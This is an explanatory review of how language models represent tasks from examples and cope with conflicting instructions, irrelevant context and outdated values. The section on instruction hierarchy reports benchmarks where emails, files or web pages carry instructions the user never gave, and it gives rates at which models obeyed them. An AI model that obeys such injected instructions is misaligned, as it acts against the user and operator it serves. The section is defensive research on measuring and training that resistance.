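If a model has worked out the task from examples, its hidden states should carry the result. Todd and colleagues tested this in 2023 with function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, describe the method. Researchers give a model many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as finding opposites, and record each head's output at the last token. They select a small set of heads that strongly affect the right answer, average each one's output over the prompts, and add up the averages:

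v = Σ ā

They then give the model a prompt without examples, such as "fast,", and add *v* to the last token's hidden state *h* at one layer:

h′ = h + v

The remaining layers continue from h′, and the model tends to answer "slow". Because *v* is an average over prompts with different words, it should contain little information about any particular word pair.

Researchers usually find the right heads by intervening on them one at a time. Adler and colleagues instead chose the heads whose output differs most from its average over ordinary text. This took a single run of the model, and the resulting function vectors worked about as well.

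Task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in the same year, don't require researchers to choose heads. Researchers copy the last token's whole hidden state from a prompt with examples over the last token's hidden state in a prompt without them. The copied state includes the output of the feed-forward networks as well as the heads. Overwriting erases the token's previous state, whereas a function vector is added to it. But the new word has its own hidden states at an earlier position, so heads in later layers can still attend to it.

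A vector that makes a model perform a task may not be one the model forms by itself. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector instead of extracting one, adjusting its numbers until the model gave the right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors did better than both kinds of extracted vector at every layer. When added at early layers, they matched or beat a prompt with eight examples. An extracted vector is better evidence about in-context learning because it comes from the model's own processing of the examples, but its success doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it.

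### When the task vector forms

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied where task vectors form in a prompt. In their prompts, "Q:" came before each word and "A:" before its partner. In Google's Gemma 3 models, hidden states from the colon after the final "A" could restore the task in a prompt without examples, and this worked better when the original prompt had more examples. Hidden states from the other formatting tokens restored almost nothing in most of the 14 simple tasks.

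Yet a probe could identify almost perfectly which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained from any of these tokens. Its accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary, so it wasn't only detecting the topic. The task's identity was therefore available throughout the prompt once the model had seen a full example, but mainly the tokens just before an answer held it in a form that could restart the task. The model may not need to keep the task active between answers, since its heads can read the examples in the context again.

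The contrast isn't absolute. In the main test, the researchers moved each hidden state to the same kind of token in the new prompt. Moving states from the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A" partly restored the task, so some of the failures may come from where the researchers placed them.

Two of the tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits among three words, didn't fit into a single vector. The models improved at both as they saw more examples, but even with 32 examples the vector recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate steps, which one hidden state at one layer may not capture.

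### Swapping one inferred task for another

If a vector carries the inferred task, replacing it with one from another task should change the answer predictably. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested this in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of probabilities describes it completely. Suppose one chain almost always moves from state 1 to state 2 and back, while another almost always stays in its current state. After reading 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, a network trained on both should infer the first chain and predict 2.

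When the training data contained few chains, the networks memorised their tables and used the context to identify the right one. They did this in three steps. The first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second layer's attention, spread widely over the sequence, averaged these vectors:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Its feed-forward network then predicted the next state from the current state and the task vector φ. The researchers took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table, although every state in the context came from the second. In the example above, it would predict 1 instead of 2.

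This is strong evidence that φ carries the inferred task. It also shows that attention can be useful without being selective, because a head that spreads its weight over the whole context can collect evidence that no single token contains.

But the swap tests whether a network recognises a chain it has memorised, not whether it can learn a new one. With more than about 94 chains in the training data, the networks first learned a general method that didn't require identifying the chain. They used an induction head to look up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, they would later switch to memorising if trained for long enough. A network that had memorised its chains did badly on sequences from any other chain, because it could only use the tables it had memorised.

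### Instructions, requests and documents in one stream

People usually give chat models instructions instead of examples. A transformer receives the operator's system instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens, such as one that opens the user's turn, mark where each part begins, but the attention formula treats them like any other token. To handle a sentence as part of a document, the model has to carry information about where the document begins from the markers to the positions where it matters. It also has to learn in training what a marker implies, for instance that orders in a document aren't orders to the model.

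OpenAI's intended order of priority puts system messages first, then the application developer, then the user, and finally the output of tools, which includes retrieved documents. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by going through the roles from the top. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of replies still allowed and Cᵢ the set that the next role's instructions permit. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

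Suppose the system message requires French, and the user asks for English in under 50 words. No reply can satisfy both, so the formula, taken literally, drops the word limit along with the request for English. The paper's own explanation, that only the conflicting instructions should be ignored, is more sensible. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason about precedence, likewise aims for models to reject the conflicting part of a request and still help with the rest.

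### How reliably models keep the order

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In others, an email, file or web page contains an instruction the user didn't give. The figures are percentages of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-priority requirement.

| Model | System over user | User over tool content |
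|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The authors work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, and newer models have come out since. Still, the differences between models are far too large to be noise. On tests without a conflict, the average was above 96% on both sides, so the failures come from the conflict and not from the tasks. A model can satisfy some of the prohibitions just by refusing, so a pass doesn't always mean that it did what the user wanted.

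When documents contained instructions to disclose information, models resisted them in about 80% of cases, but they resisted those about the format of the reply, such as its language, in only about half.

McCauley and colleagues also varied the system message. On average, models resisted instructions in tool content 63.4% of the time with no warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%. The warning couldn't have helped so much unless Grok could already tell the document apart from the user's request. It lacked the rule that instructions in a document don't count. Qwen 3 stayed at about 5%, which could mean that it couldn't tell the two apart, or that it could but followed the document anyway.

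Training can strengthen the intended order. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts whose outcomes a short program can check. By their own measurements, its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, though its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71% to 66%.

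Developers who use other models to grade replies during training could teach a model to wrongly prioritize the user's instructions over the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges tend to prefer replies that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of examples where the two often conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

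Real agents may also need more priority levels than system, developer, user and tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) presents 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved.

### What a model represents during a conflict

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in a structured data format (JSON) or in plain text. Given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system message and the user disagreed, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time.

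They also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Compared with that baseline, Gemma-4-31B was 45 percentage points more likely to follow an instruction in the system message, and Llama 3.1 8B was 29 points less likely. The markers clearly affected Llama's choice, but in the opposite direction to the one intended. This may be because the user's instruction was closer to the task, which was also in the user's message.

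A probe at the last token before the reply could predict with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions Llama would follow. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict, its wording and which instruction was in the system message reached 80%. The probe predicts Llama's behavior rather than which instruction should take priority, so its accuracy doesn't show that Llama represented the system message as having more authority but followed the other instruction anyway.

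The researchers then added a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards the system message. The vector averaged the directions from four probes, each trained on a different conflict. Compliance rose from 13% to 53%, counting only coherent replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%, so the best direction for predicting an outcome is not always the best one for changing it. This test covered one model and four conflicts, all about format or wording.

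Another approach works on attention directly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes FocalLoRA, a method that identifies the attention heads that respond to conflicting instructions and retrains those heads.

### Requests with several possible tasks

Word pairs and Markov chains have one correct task, but many requests don't. Suppose a user pastes a supplier's contract and writes, "Can you look at this?" They may want a summary, a check for errors, or advice on whether to sign. The contract may also include the instruction "sign and return within ten days", which is meant for the user, not the model.

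Yang and colleagues define recognition heads by a fixed set of labels, which the contract request doesn't have. In their classification tasks, adding the recognition heads' output to a prompt without examples restored the accuracy that examples would have given, and the learning heads' output helped less. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, vectors from the learning heads worked better. Which heads matter evidently depends on the kind of task, and even a short review is much more constrained than the contract request.

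Some language tasks don't transfer well either. Yanaka and Yamamoto used only sentences that the models handled correctly when given ten examples. Without examples, extracted vectors could get GPT-J-6B to pick out the negating word, such as "not", with about 90% accuracy, and Qwen3-4B with about 80%. Accuracy was between 0% and 50% for finding the part of the sentence that the word negates.

Li and colleagues tested prompts in which each answer combined different tasks. The vector from the token before the answer supported only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas between the parts, though intervening on the commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks. If longer requests work the same way, the model has no single vector for the whole request and has to retrieve each task when it reaches that part of the answer.

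The small transformers of Gibson and colleagues can represent uncertainty about the task. Their task vector reflects how probable each known chain is, so it can represent two chains as plausible at once. Blending the two chains' predictions is then the right way to predict the next state. A reply to the contract request can't blend a summary and legal advice in the same way, so the model has to choose one, give both in turn or ask which the user wants.

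The first few words of the reply may determine which task the model performs. Once the model has written "In summary", those words are part of its context and make a summary much more likely. Two runs on the same request have the same hidden states, apart from rounding, until the program picks different tokens. So if one run produces a summary and the other advice, the random choice of a token caused the difference, and the model had not settled on one task beforehand.

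## Do length and irrelevant material in the context change the answer?

A model that has picked the right task can still give a wrong answer because of other material in its context. The effect of irrelevant text is hard to isolate, because adding it also makes the context longer and may move the relevant part. Some recent experiments separate these effects, but most record only the model's answers, so they can't show whether attention was responsible.

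### Two findings from 2023

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Freda Shi and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. The models' accuracy dropped substantially. *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) gives an example of such a mistake. Megan has 5 pieces of candy. Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more, so the correct answer for Mary is 25. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence saying that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Meta's Llama 2 70B put the 1,000 into its equation and answered 328.

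In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. Both 2023 studies scored only the models' answers. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) builds on the *Lost in the Middle* data and adds a score for how much each attention head attends to the relevant document.

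Newer models do much better on simple versions of the position test, as DeepSeek-V3.2's needle-in-a-haystack results showed. But the planted fact in these tests usually stands out from the text around it, whereas Nelson Liu's irrelevant documents resembled the right one because they came from a search on the same question.

Order can also matter because of the causal mask. If a reading test puts the answer options before the passage, the hidden states of the options can't contain anything from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) put the passage first and then blocked attention from the options to it. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 82.1% to 58.8% on one set of reading questions, and by 15 points on average over four sets. When the options came before the passage, patching in their hidden states from a passage-first prompt improved accuracy. These experiments change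 the attention or what it has produced, so they are good evidence that attention is part of why order matters. They don't explain why facts in the middle of a long text are harder to use.

### Is length harmful by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) by adding filler and hiding it from attention. The hidden tokens still took up positions, so the relevant text was as far away as it would have been with visible filler. With 30,000 hidden tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7.9%. Dispersion can't explain this drop, because hidden tokens receive no attention weight.

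Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, got a similar drop with the same method but argues that hiding the filler causes it. In Liu's main test, small open models had to recall a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". The filler consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when it was hidden. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that hidden filler leaves in the positions, which models never encounter in training.

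This undermines the hidden-filler method, but it doesn't show that length is always harmless. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu didn't test longer visible filler on MMLU, so it might still lower scores on questions that require more than finding a sentence.

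Liu then replaced the neutral filler with sentences of the same form as the one containing the code. In contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Liu concludes that models fail on long contexts when the contents compete for attention.

But much of this competition came from contradictions. Liu picked the nouns for the added sentences from a list of 51, so many of those sentences gave the river a different code. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 rival codes on average. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, some prompts contained no rival code, and the models answered 97% to 100% of those correctly. At those lengths, irrelevant sentences did almost no harm, even when they looked just like the relevant one.

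Liu also measured attention in every trial, using the eight heads that focused most on the right sentence when it stood alone. The less attention these heads gave that sentence, the less likely the model was to produce the right code. Across the five models, the logarithm of this attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the code's log probability fell, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In contexts with no rival code, the attention share explained only 2% to 10%, so the relationship probably reflects mainly how the heads split their weight between contradictory sentences. Liu didn't intervene on the attention, so these results don't show that low attention caused the errors.

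### Irrelevant rules in logic puzzles

It is easier to be sure that added material is irrelevant in logic puzzles. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a chain of four rules like "if X0 then X1", with random labels, and asked whether the last item followed from the first. They mixed in up to 128 rules about unrelated labels and scored only the answers.

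Most models were still reliable with 32 irrelevant rules, and nine of the 16 stayed at or above 95% accuracy with up to 128. The reasoning model deepseek-r1:14b dropped the most, to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. That is 13 correct answers out of 20, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

This test may be too easy, because the correct answer was always "True". In another part of the study, one premise contradicted the chain, so the correct answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models without reasoning training almost never gave that answer and usually still answered "True". A high score on the distractor test therefore doesn't prove that a model found the relevant rules.

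*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles with three possible answers and distractors that share terms with the real rules. Suppose a real rule is that students who have passed the exam and taken the final course can graduate. A distractor might be that students who have passed the exam and own a bicycle can graduate. If nothing else in the puzzle mentions bicycles, this rule doesn't affect the answer, but the model has to work that out.

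The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 576 puzzles at each level.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.4 |

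The distractors added about 600 tokens, so Zheng and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the original puzzles with 600 tokens of text labelled as unimportant. The model scored 75.7%, almost the same as with no added text. This suggests that the distractors lowered its score almost entirely because of their content rather than their length. However, the researchers ran this control only on Qwen3-32B, and text labelled as unimportant is especially easy to ignore. They also recorded only answers, so the lower score with distractors could come from attention to the wrong rules or from mistakes in later reasoning steps.

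### Stable averages, unstable answers

Irrelevant text can change many answers without changing the average score. Suppose researchers ask a model four questions many times each, with and without irrelevant text. With the text, accuracy on the first question falls from 90% to 30%, and accuracy on the second rises from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on the other two stays at 75%, so the average is 65% both with and without the text.

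Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measure this with the absolute size of each change. If Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question *i*, and there are *N* questions, then

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

In the example, the average change is zero and the instability is (60 + 60 + 0 + 0)/4, or 30 points. Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss on the worst-affected 10% of questions.

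Researchers put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before exam and factual questions. Each model answered each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. Two batches of 20 answers would differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers estimated that difference and subtracted it from the last two columns below. All figures are percentage points.

| Model and test | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst 10% |
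|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA (short factual questions) | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA (hard science questions) | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

In most of the tests, the average changed by no more than about 2 points, though it sometimes changed more for DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models tested without reasoning.

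The made-up words contained no facts that could mislead a model, yet even ten tokens of them had some effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so nobody could have identified them from the questions alone. A model's answers changed somewhat more on questions it was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse. One possible explanation is that any added text slightly disturbs the computation and changes close decisions. Consistent with this, the questions affected by random web pages and other kinds of text partly overlapped in GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues scored only the answers, so they can't say whether attention is involved.

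Training that improves a model can also make it less stable. The chat version of Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, against 58.5% for the base version, but it lost 40.7 points on its worst-affected 10% of questions, while the base version lost 24.5.

None of these experiments tested the newest frontier models with hundreds of thousands of tokens of irrelevant material. Some models accept a million tokens, a hundred times as many as Zhang and colleagues added, and the logic puzzles were even shorter.

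### Does reasoning help or hurt?

In the logic puzzles, reasoning greatly reduced the effect of distractors. With 20 distractors, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.5 points without reasoning and 2.6 with it. GPT-5.4 lost 13.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 at its high reasoning setting. Zhang and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its loss on the worst-affected MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4.

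Raising reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst losses for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule, which are framing errors that careful calculation can't fix.

Images gave the opposite result. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) edited 506 images to add a clear, factually correct detail that was irrelevant to the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, while five versions of it trained to reason lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

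Sun and colleagues argue that the models treat the added detail as evidence and reason from it. They checked whether each response mentioned the detail, but they didn't measure attention. GPT-5 mentioned the detail in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the figures were 68% and 32%.

This fits their account but doesn't prove it, since a model that can't solve a problem may use any detail in the image. One of the reasoning models, Vision-R1, also fits the account poorly, because it mentioned the added details no more often than the model it was built from but lost nearly twice as much accuracy.

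The text and image results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues compared two modes of the same model, while Sun and colleagues compared a base model with versions that other groups had trained further. That training could have made the models more sensitive to irrelevant material for reasons unrelated to how long they reason. Reasoning could also both reduce and increase distraction. It gives a model a chance to identify a detail as irrelevant, but if the model writes the detail down as evidence, that sentence becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

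Irrelevant context can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same maths problems when the context contained additional material. On a set of olympiad problems, performance fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The shorter reasoning may have caused the errors, but the correlation doesn't establish that. Researchers could test this by making the models reason for their usual length and checking whether accuracy recovers. These results are also based on the models' output, not on measurements of their attention.

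Zheng and colleagues saw the reverse in their puzzles, where more distractors led to longer reasoning. Perhaps rules that look relevant give a model more to check, while long unrelated text makes it stop reasoning early for some other reason.

### System 2 Attention

If irrelevant material causes errors, one remedy is to remove it before the model answers. Weston and Sukhbaatar call their version System 2 Attention, after the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Despite the name, it leaves the attention heads as they are. It calls the same model twice:

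x′ = model(instruction to keep only the useful parts of x)

y = model(x′)

Here *x* is the original prompt, *x′* is the rewritten one and *y* is the answer. The second call does not include *x*. In the candy problem, the rewrite left out the sentence about Max's books, and Llama 2 then answered 25.

The main test used 200 factual questions with the user's opinion added, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The opinion could be right or wrong. The test compared several prompts, all with Llama 2 70B.

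| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Original and rewritten prompt together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

The researchers told the model to remove opinions when rewriting, so they had already decided what was irrelevant. In the arithmetic test, the model had to judge relevance itself, and the gain was smaller. When the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. Simply telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help.

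Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude from the third row of the table that attention has to be hard (excluding irrelevant text completely) rather than soft (giving it a small weight). This goes beyond their evidence, since they measured only answers, and the difference between 74.5% and 80.3% is about 12 questions. The result does suggest that an opinion can sway a model even when the context also contains a version without it.

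The method's main weakness is that the same model that misjudges relevance also does the filtering. It can still work, because a model may judge which sentences matter better when asked directly than while solving the problem. But if the first call removes something important, the second call can't recover it. Keeping the original prompt avoids that loss but also keeps the distractor. An apparent distractor can also be useful. When the user's opinion was right, it helped the model answer, and filtering removed that help.

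The filter may work worst on instructions that apply to a whole session. Like the indexer in sparse attention, it could drop the early limit on the production server because the latest request is about something else. Weston and Sukhbaatar didn't test anything like this. They note that rewriting takes extra computation and that weaker models sometimes copy long passages incorrectly. A brief literature search found no later test of the method, so it isn't clear how much it would help current models, which are already better at ignoring distractors.

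## Why do models act on information that has been superseded?

An outdated fact can be harder to ignore than an irrelevant one, because it matches the question as well as the current fact does. In the "kill the process" example, the old process number stays in the conversation after the restart, and the model has to infer that a new one has replaced it.

### Stale binding

*When Context Changes* (Guo et al., September 2026) calls this error stale binding, which occurs when a model answers with an old value of the right variable even though the context contains a newer one. In one of the paper's dialogues, a user first prefers a visual learning style and then switches to reading. The user later changes a music preference to electronic, and finally mentions that visual was an earlier choice and no longer applies. When asked for the learning style set in the most recent explicit update, Qwen2.5-7B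 answered "visual", while GPT-4o correctly answered "reading". Answering "electronic" would have been a different mistake, because it would have confused two variables.

A simpler test isolated the error. It gave one variable several values in turn, within a prompt of 20, 40 or 80 lines, and filled the other lines with unrelated material. With two old values, Qwen's accuracy fell from 91% at 20 lines to 70% at 80. With eight, it fell from 51% to 38%. In prompts of the same length where the variable had only one value, Qwen was almost always right. Length therefore did little harm by itself, but it lowered accuracy when the prompt also contained old values. Of Qwen's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

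Larger models handled more updates before failing. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o got seven of 50 answers wrong, each time giving an old value. It made no errors on matched prompts without updates.

The 1,200 main dialogues are harder to interpret than this test because in half of them the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Qwen answered 12.3% of that half correctly, and GPT-4o answered 79.7%. Rewording the remark to say that the old value no longer applied raised these figures to 62.5% and 98.5%, so the ambiguous wording had caused many of the errors.

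It hadn't caused all of them. In another comparison, the researchers moved a clearly labelled obsolete value closer to the question, from at least 20 messages before it to at most eight. Qwen answered with the old value 14.8% of the time before the move and 36.7% after it. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

### Interference from repeated updates

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a test of this for language models. The models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", in mixed order, and then had to give the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. The largest models declined more slowly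 than the others, many of which ended near zero.

Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and asked about fewer categories to rule out length as the cause. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% with two categories and under 5% with 46. Neither length nor the number of old values per category can explain that drop, because both stayed the same. The result shows that tracking many variables at once lowered the model's accuracy, so the Berkeley comparison is better evidence about the effect of old values.

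Telling the models to forget earlier updates barely helped. At 100 updates, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors then clustered on values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant answers, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the break also makes the model give less weight to everything before it, which is a problem if a later question needs the history.

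Studies disagree about which old value models return when they get the current one wrong. When Guo and colleagues gave Qwen eight old values, the most recent accounted for 44% of the old-value errors, against 12.5% by chance, and the first never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), a comparison of 39 models, reports that models returned early values instead. Wang and Sun found that with few updates, models returned values just before the current one, and with many, they returned much earlier values or words that weren't in the prompt. The number of updates may therefore explain the disagreement, though the tests also differ in other ways. In the 39-model study, more than 97% of wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so users would usually have no warning.

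*Compress and Forget* (2026) adapts Wang and Sun's task and reports that compressing a model through quantization, which stores its parameters at lower precision, increases interference.

Wang and Sun suggest that limited resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Results from newer models make this harder to defend. When Guo and colleagues gave models one current identifier and 256 old ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 prompts correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34, while GPT-4o never got more than four right. But Guo and colleagues asked for one value instead of the 46 in Wang and Sun's test, so their results don't show that the newer models would pass that test.

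### Frontier models and long logs

Guo and colleagues found a task on which newer models often failed. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release system, where 16 slots each hold one item. A typical operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle, but it has no effect if someone aborted it or ran it only in a test environment. The models had to say which item was in a particular slot at the end. They had the starting contents, the rules and the whole log, but no tools.

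GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of the Opus runs hit the output limit before giving an answer. When given the final contents of the slots instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly.

These logs test state reconstruction, since they never list the final contents and the model has to work them out by following items through a long series of moves. In one failed run, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then misread one, which is a slip in a long calculation rather than a preference for an old fact. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence that it favors old facts, because with 16 items changing places hundreds of times, almost any wrong item will have been there at some point. The researchers couldn't measure attention in these closed models, so the results don't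 show whether it played a part.

In a smaller test, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log recorded each effect directly, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues gave four frontier models booking and scheduling problems whose constraints changed several times, with each change stated outright. The models chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the remaining responses were missing or in an invalid format rather than wrong decisions. So far, there is little evidence that frontier models often prefer an old value to a plainly stated new one.

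An agent can also act on outdated information because the new value never reaches its context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a free-shipping threshold of 100 from a file. Someone then lowers it to 50 outside the agent's view, and the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. Better attention can't fix this, so the agent has to read the file again.

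### What happens inside open models

The probe results described earlier show that when Qwen gives an old value, the current one usually remains readable in its hidden states. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe gave the current value a mean probability of 82.2% on such errors. The much smaller Pythia-160M retained less. When it failed, the probe's probability for the current value fell from 81% just after the update to 35% at the question, still above the roughly 22% that shuffled labels could reach.

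In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) got a different result from eight models in conversations about bookings and other services. Probes could read both the old and the new value where the user had stated them. But just before the model wrote its search query, probes could tell which was current only 48–59% of the time, where chance was 50%. The results may differ because of when each study read the hidden state. Guo and colleagues read it after a question had named the variable, while Dokme and Heck read it before the model had chosen which detail to write. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the detail, the accuracy of a probe for exact values rose from 18–31% to 62–94%, so a model may gather the value only when it is about to use it.

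To see whether attention favoured old values, Guo and colleagues added up the weight on all old assignments and divided by the weight on old and current ones together:

old share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

Attention drift is a shift in attention towards old values. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length. Qwen also failed more often when there were more old values, which the adjustment doesn't directly cover, so part of the gap may reflect harder prompts. In Llama, the gap was only 1.2 points and could easily be zero.

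A conflicting update shifted attention towards the old value in all five models with reliable controls, compared with prompts of the same length that had no such update. This happened even when the model answered correctly.

Component replacement tests the cause more directly. The researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and made a successful copy of each by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments, so that they no longer competed. Then they patched parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the difference in answer scores returned:

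recovery = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Here *g* is the score of the current value minus the score of the old one. Replacing the keys of the old assignments recovered 49.2%, which is good evidence that the match between the question and those assignments contributed to the errors. Replacing late hidden states recovered 78.1%, which is less informative because those states nearly determine the answer. Replacing only the key of the current assignment worsened the result by 21.3%, so the error doesn't seem to come from a weak key for the current value.

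In Pythia, removing heads that promote old values corrected many errors. One head in the model gave the current value 75% of its attention weight when the model answered correctly and 40% when the model answered with an old value. Its value pathway favoured the current word about equally in both cases, so the head could still copy the right value but attended to it less.

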